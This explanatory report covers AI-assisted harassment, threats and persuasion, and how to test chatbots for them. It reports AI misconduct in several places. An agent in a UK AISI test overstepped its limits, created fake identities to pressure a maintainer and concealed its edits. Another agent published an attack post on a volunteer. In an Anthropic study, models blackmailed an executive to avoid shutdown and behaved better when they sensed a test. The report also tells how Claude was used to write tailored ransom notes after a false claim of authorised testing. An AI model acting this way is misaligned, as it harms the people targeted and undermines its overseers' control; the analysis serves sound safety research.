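Fraudsters could already use translation software, but someone still had to decide what to say and paste each message back and forth. A chatbot can do the whole job, including answering unexpected questions at any hour. As a result, criminal groups no longer have to recruit speakers of each language, and people whose language few foreigners learn are less protected than before.

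Clumsy wording also becomes a less useful warning sign. In the simulated romance scam by Gressel and colleagues, 20 of 22 volunteers could identify the AI, but only after researchers told them one of their two partners was an AI.

Labelling a chatbot as foreign may not make it less persuasive either. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 American adults talked to the same chatbot, labelled as either American or Chinese, and the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. However, the topics included domestic surveillance and social media, and people might resist a "Chinese" chatbot more if it argued about Taiwan. Because only the label differed, the experiment also doesn't show how well a model developed in China would persuade Americans.

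An operator who can't read the conversation loses some control, because they may not notice when the chatbot uses the wrong form of address, mixes in another language or invents a bank. Translating the messages back catches only some of these mistakes. Such mistakes are most likely in languages where models still produce gibberish, so the models' poor fluency gives speakers of those languages a little protection, which better models will remove.

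Language mistakes matter less in harassment than in persuasion. A threat can frighten someone even if its grammar is poor, and a sender who wants to cause distress doesn't need to keep the victim's trust. The language barrier may instead hinder people who could help. A moderator who doesn't know the language may miss an insult or a veiled threat in messages that look harmless, especially if it depends on local slang. Safety tests should therefore cover both the language the victim reads and the one the operator writes in, and include people who would recognise a threat in both.

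## Judging whether a chatbot will harass or threaten someone

Researchers can't ethically test harassment on volunteers as they can persuasion, so the evidence comes mainly from criminal cases, company reports and tests with fictional victims. In most of the cases, a person used AI against someone else. In a few, an AI agent pressured someone without being told to.

### Five questions to ask in order

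1. Who directed the conduct? It could be a user, an operator or nobody.
2. Did it target a particular person? A chatbot that is rude to everyone is a bad product, but it isn't harassing anyone in particular.
3. Did it happen more than once? One cruel message can be a threat, but harassment takes repetition.
4. What could the target reasonably fear? Embarrassment, losing a job and being attacked at home call for very different responses.
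5. What did the AI add? It might have supplied volume, personal detail, a false identity or encouragement. If it added nothing, the case reveals little about chatbots, even if one was involved.

### What the law requires

Two statutes and a court ruling show how much depends on the answers.

| Legal test | Conduct | State of mind | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal stalking statute (18 U.S.C. 2261A), online and phone provisions | Two or more acts with a continuing purpose | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to watch someone for those ends | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial emotional distress |
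| *Counterman v. Colorado* (US Supreme Court, 2023) | A threat of violence | At least recklessness | None specified by the ruling |
| Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (England and Wales) | Conduct on at least two occasions | The person knew, or ought to have known, that it was harassment | Harassment includes alarm or distress; a more serious offence requires fear of violence |

Prosecutors can rely on either effect in the US statute. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Palm Beach County Man Sentenced for Cyberstalking Two Victims* describes a case, with no reported use of AI, in which messages put a victim in reasonable fear of death.

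*Counterman* concerned a man who had sent a singer hundreds of messages. The court held that a state can punish someone for a threat only if they had some awareness that it was threatening. Recklessness is enough, meaning that the sender knew of a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway.

The charity's fifty polite messages to the bereaved woman could meet the English test, because a reasonable person would realise they distressed her once she had asked the charity to stop. The US statute would be harder to apply, because a charity that only wanted money may not have intended to harass her. The threat to reveal her debts to her employer involves no violence, so it falls under the laws on blackmail and extortion.

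All these tests depend on what a person intended, knew or should have known. Software has no legal state of mind, so a court would have to consider what the user, operator or developer intended or knew, or should have known. This is simple when someone set up a chatbot to harass a victim, but much harder when a chatbot harasses someone without having been set up to do so.

### A chatbot with the victim's name and address

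James Florence, an IT worker from Massachusetts, spent 16 years harassing women he knew. He hacked victims' accounts, impersonated them and posted thousands of fake sexual images, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

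Florence also set up at least three chatbots with one victim's name, picture and personal details, and the chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* identifies the victim as a university professor and lists CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which let users design their own characters, among the services he used.

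Florence directed the conduct, which targeted one woman, and each new conversation repeated it. She could reasonably fear that a stranger would arrive at her home expecting sex. Using a false identity, the chatbots could answer many strangers at any hour without Florence having to type. They automated a method similar to one he had already used by hand on another victim, when he wrote a false profile of her and posted her address. The nine-year sentence covers the whole campaign, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the chatbots caused.

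These chatbots could put the woman in danger without contacting her, so a tester who searched only for insults or threats sent to her would find nothing. The warning sign was in the chatbots' instructions, which combined a private person's name with sexual role-play and directions for finding her.

### Encouraging the person who harasses

Brett Dadig, of Pennsylvania, harassed and threatened 11 women in 2025, in person and through his podcast, social media, texts and calls. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). A judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

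Dadig's plea establishes what he did, but ChatGPT's part in it remains an allegation. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that prosecutors alleged ChatGPT encouraged him to continue his podcast because the hostility it attracted could earn him money. They also alleged that it told him to keep messaging women and to look for a wife in places such as athletic communities. Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend".

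Much of this comes from what Dadig said on his own podcast, and someone looking for approval may repeat only the approving parts of a conversation. Even from complete chat logs, no one could tell what he would have done without the chatbot. According to the indictment, gyms in Pittsburgh were already banning him for harassing women in the summer of 2024. TribLive reports that his lawyer told the court he was severely mentally ill at the time of the crimes.

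A tester can still use the case by giving a chatbot the same request for dating advice with and without the man's history of harassment, and checking whether the answer changes. Telling a man to look for a partner at a gym is ordinary advice, but it is dangerous if gyms have banned him for harassing women. A sycophantic chatbot might fail this test without writing anything abusive.

Some users tell a chatbot that they plan to harm someone who doesn't know about the plan. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) reports that Darren Zhou, a former financial analyst in Florida, reached a plea deal on charges of threats and cyberstalking. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI over conversations in which he planned to murder a former girlfriend. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that a court gave him eight years'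 probation in August 2026. A private chat like this doesn't by itself harass the target, who receives nothing, but it can reveal what the user intends to do.

### Threats that show the target

Caitlin Roper, who works for an Australian activist group, received hundreds of harassing posts in 2025 after campaigning against video games that glorify sexual violence. Some contained apparently AI-made images of her dead. In some videos she wore a blue floral dress that she owns, according to The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times.

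A newspaper had published a photo of Roper in that dress years earlier, so the videos didn't prove that anyone had been near her. But a person who recognises her own clothes in a picture of her death may not be able to tell how the sender knew about them. The AI added personal detail, and Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper that one profile picture is now enough to produce it.

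Some of the harassers also claimed to have used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to work out how to find the women at home and in local cafés. Such a claim can frighten someone even if it is false. Separately, a Minneapolis lawyer accused Grok of giving an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into his house and assaulting him. xAI did not reply to the newspaper, and the article mentions no court finding in either matter.

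In another case, James Strahler received a 15-year sentence in September 2026 for crimes involving real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The AI in that case made pictures, so the case offers little evidence about what a chatbot will say.

People can make frightening images without generative AI. In 2023 someone sent a Florida judge a video in which an attacker killed a character who looked and walked like her. The video was probably made with a customisation tool in the game *Grand Theft Auto 5*.

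### Ransom notes written for each victim

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. The report gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 for the demands, but also mentions some above $500,000.

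Claude analysed the stolen files and used them to write a separate ransom note for each victim. The notes gave exact financial figures and numbers of employees, and warned of penalties under the regulations that applied to each victim's industry. Claude also suggested how much to demand and listed other ways to profit, such as extorting the individuals whose data the criminal had stolen.

The threats were coercion because they were tied to a demand. They mainly targeted organisations, which can't feel alarm, but an employee or patient whose records were in the files could reasonably fear exposure. A criminal could have written these notes by hand, but Claude read the files and tailored the threats quickly enough for one person to do the work of a team.

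This description of the case is Anthropic's own, and no court has tested it as one tested the charges against Florence. The notes Anthropic published are simulated examples. The company banned the accounts. It doesn't report how many victims paid, so the case shows that Claude could write a tailored demand, but not that tailoring made people more likely to pay.

The criminal had falsely told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. A model that refuses an open request for a ransom note may therefore still help someone who describes the same work as legitimate.

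### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a small improvement to the code. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

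The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared and did not explain why. If the operator told the truth, nobody ordered the attack. But the operator might be blamed for it, and so has an obvious reason to deny ordering it.

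The post clearly targeted one person, but it would be a poor fit for the stalking laws, because a single post is probably not a course of conduct and nothing in these accounts suggests that Shambaugh had reason to fear violence. It could still damage his reputation, because it can keep turning up in searches for his name. The damage can also spread through news coverage. Shambaugh's follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, an error the site admitted.

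The six days make the operator's responsibility harder to judge. An operator who doesn't foresee an attack has not intended it, but one who reads the post and leaves the agent running knows what it might do next. The English test is what a reasonable person with the same information would have realised. It might therefore cover a careless operator who lacked the intent that US law requires, but only if there was a second occasion.

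### Fake accounts in a security test

A more serious case came from a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation's intended limits and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

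The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also tried to contact people directly and get them to run malicious code. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

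AISI had told the agent to solve the exercise, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agent pressured a real person while posing as several strangers. No threats were reported, so he had little reason to fear for his safety, but false identities can make one persistent request look like agreement among several people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

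AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% for Mythos 5 covers every kind of unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, not just creating fake accounts. With only 43 runs, the true rate of such actions under these conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The results for the other five models are even less certain, since they averaged about nine runs each. A model that took such actions in one run in five would still have about a 13% chance of taking none in nine runs (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13).

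The conditions also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable to the agent by the intended route. But the agent also overstepped in runs where it had everything it needed.

The agent may have thought the people were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In its account of these experiments, AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Asking a model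 whether it would pressure someone is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains it, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

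### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, it gave 16 models from several developers control of the email system at a fictional company. Each model could read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers recorded whether it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

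In a test scenario where they faced being shut down, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The scenario deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so this rate does not estimate how often they would blackmail someone in a real office. It does show that they could find personal information, recognise it as leverage and write a threat without being told to. Instructions not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

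In a version where Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. This suggests that a model that recognises tests could behave much better in them than elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model's beliefs caused the difference, because they weren't randomly assigned.

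Anthropic has since reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards do not blackmail anyone in this scenario. But it also found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test could make the model misbehave more. The scenario is also famous, and a developer can train a model to avoid a known mistake. The fake accounts in AISI's exercise came from a later Claude model in a different situation, so an assessor needs scenarios that the developer has not seen.

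### How testers measure refusal

In the simplest test, a tester gives the model a list of single requests, such as one for an abusive message to a named person, and counts how often it refuses. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests from 2024, has a category for harassment and bullying. As in the multilingual tests, the tester also has to read the replies, because a model can give a warning and then help anyway, or agree and produce something useless.

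Testing a chatbot with single requests misses much of the problem because harassment depends on context. "Write a short note asking her to call me" is harmless from most people, but it may be a crime if a court has ordered the sender to stay away from her, and the request alone gives no sign of such an order. New York Times reporters ran a few single-request checks and got Grok to add a bloody gunshot wound to a real person's photo. The checks show that Grok would comply, but there were too few to estimate how often.

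The tester should also include legitimate requests. A victim may want help summarising threats for the police, and a moderator may need a threat translated. A model that refuses every request containing violent words would score perfectly on a list of harmful requests but fail to help the victim or the moderator.

In a long conversation, the tester can add context gradually. Suppose a simulated user asks for help writing to a former partner. In his fifth message he mentions that she has blocked him, and in his tenth he asks for a version to send from another number. The tester records when the model stops helping, and whether it tells him to leave her alone or merely makes the note more polite. If the product has memory, the tester should repeat the last request in a new conversation to check whether the model still takes the block into account.

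Role-play products need a test of the character as well as the conversation. In fiction, one character can threaten another without harming anybody, so counting threats would exaggerate the danger. Florence's chatbots were harmful because they represented a real woman and gave out her details. A tester can create characters based on consenting people, with made-up addresses, and check whether the service accepts the characters and whether the chatbot reveals the addresses to strangers.

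When an agent has tools, the tester has to count its actions, because it might decline to write an insult but still collect a person's address, open five accounts and schedule messages to them. AgentHarm, a 2024 test that AISI helped develop, contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including harassment. It records whether the agent refuses each task and how much of the task it completes using simulated tools.

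That test covers tasks that a user requests. To check whether a chatbot will pressure people without being asked, testers need to give it an innocent goal and an obstacle, such as a maintainer who says no. They also need fake recipients and a closed network, since AISI's exercise reached real people. The agent may then guess that the people are not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the reasons it gave for thinking it was in one were often invalid.

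### What a low rate leaves out

Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for threatening messages. A user who has decided to threaten someone can try again with different words, and the victim never sees the refusals. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a threatening message, 50 independent attempts give a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent. A user may learn from each refusal, which raises the chance, or the company may close the account, which lowers it. A tester should therefore report how many attempts a determined user needs as well as the share of single requests that the model refuses.

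A score of zero also has a margin of error. If a model never fails in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests, that upper limit is about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests.

The rate also weights all failures equally, so a crude insult counts as much as a message that names the target's street, although the message gives her far more reason to be afraid. A tester can address this by scoring each failure on what matters in real cases, such as whether it identifies a real person and what that person could reasonably fear.

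A company can measure only what its own model does. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Someone whose request is refused can also switch models, or run an open model with few safeguards. A low rate of harassment by one chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a person is safe from AI-assisted harassment, even though it is good evidence about that chatbot.

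### Cases without a count

Nobody has a good count of how often people use chatbots to harass others. Prosecutors mainly see cases where someone complained and the police identified a suspect. A victim may not know whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and investigators may not ask.

Public collections of incidents have the same gaps, and they lag behind events. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026), the entry for Dadig, dates from 30 May 2026, almost six months after prosecutors announced the indictment. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a dataset of AI systems that overstepped their limits in ordinary use, including the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Such collections show what kinds of incident occur, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many conversations or agents went without an incident. An increase in entries might also only mean that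 more people are reporting incidents.

Controlled studies have compared chatbots with human debaters and canvassers, but none has compared them with human harassers. Comparing criminal cases with and without AI would not replace such a study, because prosecutors may pursue AI cases for their novelty, or because a stored chat makes them easier to prove. Researchers could safely measure part of the difference, for example by timing people with and without a chatbot as they write 50 different messages to a fictional target. That would measure how much work a chatbot saves a harasser, but not how much more fear the messages would cause.

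## Estimating the effect outside the experiment

In the experiments, everyone in the persuaded group talked to the chatbot because researchers had paid them to. A campaign or a criminal has to find people who will talk for nothing, and the effect then has to last until it matters. An assessor can estimate what a chatbot would achieve in ordinary life by multiplying a chain of figures:

total shift = people contacted × share who engage × effect on them × share of the effect that lasts − whatever opponents undo

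Leaving out the number of people gives the average shift across everyone contacted. Because the figures are multiplied together, one very small figure makes the result small, however persuasive the chatbot is.

### Who answers a campaign's texts

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

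Few voters reply to political chatbots. One campaign told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters before the April election and got just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%.

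Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, gave NPR a higher figure, 5% to 10%. But he also said 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both could be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if many replies are too short to count as a conversation. All these figures come from campaigns or firms with a reason to make the method look good.

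A single reply also involves much less interaction than the 14-minute conversations in the contest with expert humans. Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. If that also holds for the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, only two or three of every thousand people it contacted exchanged that many texts.

The Wisconsin candidate won easily, but that doesn't show the texts helped. To find out, the group would have had to leave a random set of voters off its list and compare how the two sets voted.

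### Disapproval from people who never reply

A message can also affect people who ignore it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a campaign contacting people about an issue they cared about, and asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge the approach. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it used a human or a chatbot.

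People found an openly persuasive approach less acceptable than an informative one, and more of a threat to their freedom to hold their own opinions. It also lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. Using a chatbot instead of a human had similar effects in both countries.

Participants consistently penalized chatbots on five of the six outcomes. The exception was willingness to take part, the outcome closest to engagement. People may therefore disapprove of a campaign chatbot and still be almost as likely to answer it. But participants were judging a description, and someone who gets five political texts a day may react more strongly than someone imagining one.

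### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those insertions were blatant, but a company could make subtler ones.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes a test of the subtler approach:

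1. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks, which gave them time to get used to it.
2. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an unmodified version.
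3. After eight weeks, everyone answered questions about basic income. Some of those who had used the unmodified version then had one openly persuasive conversation about it and answered again.

The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval from about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of hidden argument changed the result of that vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and one open conversation changed it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

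Part of the gap exists because the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to the product. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

The rarity of persuasive conversations doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had one by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people the arguments reached, which is only a fifth of 0.36. Those people typically read 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. More persuasive conversations might not have increased the effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice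 as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no more.

Users in the treatment group were also slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably have more effect, but it would also lose more users and be easier to catch.

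A determined company could have a larger effect than the researchers measured, because they changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train the model to persuade. The effect could also be smaller, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue that comes up naturally when people talk about jobs and money, whereas abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations.

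Even so, a weak effect can have a larger average impact than a strong one if it reaches many more people. If a campaign achieved the full effect of 0.36 standard deviations by text message, but only among the 1.7% who reply, the average across everyone it contacted would be 0.006 standard deviations. The average effect of the hidden arguments across the whole group was more than five times as large. The comparison is rough because the hidden effect could be close to zero, but it suggests that an assessor should worry more about a company whose chatbot people already use every day than about a campaign with a very persuasive chatbot.

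### How much is left months later

Several teams have gone back to participants to see how much of the effect remained:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Levers study, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Election chatbots (Lin and colleagues) | More than a month | About a third |
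| Contest with expert humans, AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Contest with expert humans, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The first row comes from a side test in the eight-week study, run before the main experiment. In this test, the chatbot praised social media to people the researchers had paid to discuss it.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

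Changes in opinion don't seem to fade at a steady rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the change lasts. Changes to some beliefs may also last longer than changes to others. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

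The people who had talked about Save the Children got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave, though the charity still had the first donation. The effect only has to last until the person pays, signs or votes, so a campaign that talks to voters the day before an election loses little if the effect later fades.

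Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect or strengthen it. In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up, but most people heard the argument too rarely for this to be a good test.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a campaign texts a million people about a policy, 1.7% reply, and each person who replies changes their opinion as much as the participants in the contest with expert humans did.

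average shift at first = 0.017 × 12.9 = 0.22 points

average shift five to ten months later = 0.017 × 1.9 = 0.03 points

The 17,000 people who reply move a long way, but the other 983,000 don't move at all. Changing the figure for engagement changes the answer a lot:

| Who engages | Shift at first | Shift months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply and get the full effect | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin | 0.12 | 0.02 |
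| 10% reply, the top of Santalucia's range | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 1.7% reply, but only 15% of them talk long enough to be affected | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The first three rows assume that people who answer a campaign's text resemble the study's participants, but they may not. The participants were paid, which gave them a reason to keep reading, while someone answering a text can stop at any moment. People who reply may also already support the candidate, so their support can't rise much, or they may only want to complain.

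The estimate also assumes that the text has no effect on people who ignore it. If it annoyed them enough to move them 0.22 points the other way, the campaign would gain nothing. A shift that small is plausible given the disapproval that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured, although they didn't measure whether people turned against the policy itself.

The 12.9-point effect was measured on British policy questions, and voters' views of candidates in a high-profile election are harder to change. In the US presidential race, the chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested moved opposing voters by at most 3.9 points. Using 3.9 instead of 12.9 would reduce the first estimate from 0.22 to 0.07.

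Finally, the estimate doesn't account for opponents. A rival with an equally good chatbot could text the same people and cancel the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this wouldn't make the technology harmless, because the companies that supply the models could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

In Canada, the share of people choosing Mark Carney rose by 5 percentage points after they talked to the chatbot that supported him. If the Wisconsin chatbot had done as well with the 10,000 people who replied, it would have won about 500 votes from 1.1 million recipients. That could decide only an extremely close race.

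### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign also has to compare the chatbot with other ways of spending its money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combined two experiments with a simulation that accounted for how hard it is to get people's attention. It estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with the usual methods.

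At those prices, a million dollars would persuade 10,000 voters by the usual methods, or between 13,000 and 21,000 with a chatbot. But the campaign might not be able to spend the whole million on chatbots, because it gets the lower price only while it can find more people willing to talk to one. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the usual methods still scale better.

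The estimate is also based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no more persuasive than a three-minute video of a human advocate, either immediately or five weeks later. Newer models are more persuasive. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot persuaded about one and a half times as many people on college fees as an advertisement did. If the same improvement applied here and nothing else changed, the price would fall to between $32 and $50. A better model would not increase the number of people who reply.

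### Operations that mostly talk to themselves

Foreign governments and hidden sponsors also use chatbots, but Tadepalli argues that they have achieved little with them. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

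Tadepalli adds a more recent US case, in which a watchdog, the Midas Project, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but neither he nor anyone he cites measured whether they did.

This is good evidence that the known operations failed to find an audience, but weaker evidence about operations in general, because OpenAI can report only the ones it catches, and the best-run ones are presumably the hardest to catch. The report also dates from 2024, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent accounts of covert operations that use AI for two-way conversations with the public. A scale that measures how widely posts spread would miss influence in private messages.

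### Persuasion in everyday advice

Most conversations with chatbots are not part of a campaign, but when people ask for help with a decision, the answer may still unintentionally push them in one direction. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested how often this might happen. The researchers took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had simulated users ask five models these questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then checked every reply for 40 persuasive techniques.

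Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. The models relied mostly on logical argument, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human comments. In conversations about mental health, they used encouragement more often. People used negative emotion and personal stories more than the models did, and only people used threats.

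The result is less alarming than it sounds. The study counts giving reasons as a persuasion technique, but someone who asks whether to change jobs wants reasons. Almost every reply meets this measure, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that helps people think from one that steers them. The researchers also simulated all the users and didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

It does show that an assessor can't assume ordinary advice has no influence. To measure that influence, researchers could randomly assign people facing the same decision to get advice from different models, then compare their choices. If one model's users took out more loans or left their partners more often than another's, the difference would matter even if neither company had intended it.

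### Whether the missing effect proves anything

Sceptics ask why nobody has seen the results if chatbots persuade better than champion debaters. Tadepalli's main evidence is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

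Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, similarly predicted in The Spokesman-Review that it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside experiments. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible impact than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's.

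The midterms are a poor test, though. Advertisements made with AI are weak evidence about the effect of conversation. Polls already include anyone a campaign persuaded before the pollster called, so only later changes would make the results differ from the polls. The estimate above is a shift of about a fifth of a point among the people contacted. The polls missed by nearly twenty times that much for other reasons, so the results would have looked the same whether or not the chatbots worked.

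The drawback of this answer is that an effect nobody can detect in an election is usually too small to decide one, which is roughly what Tadepalli and Simon claim. The experimental results also conflict less with the sceptics' view than they seem to, because a chatbot can be very persuasive in conversation and still achieve little if few people talk to it. The covert test on Reddit doesn't settle the matter either, because although the AI did well in ordinary use, it was talking to people who had invited strangers to argue with them.

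The main disagreement is about whether engagement will stay low. It might not, for two reasons. The first is that campaigns have only just started using chatbots. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, launched in 2025 and worked with ten campaigns that year. By July 2026 it was about halfway to its target of more than a hundred campaigns. Some of its rivals will presumably learn to get more replies, although voters may also learn to ignore the chatbots.

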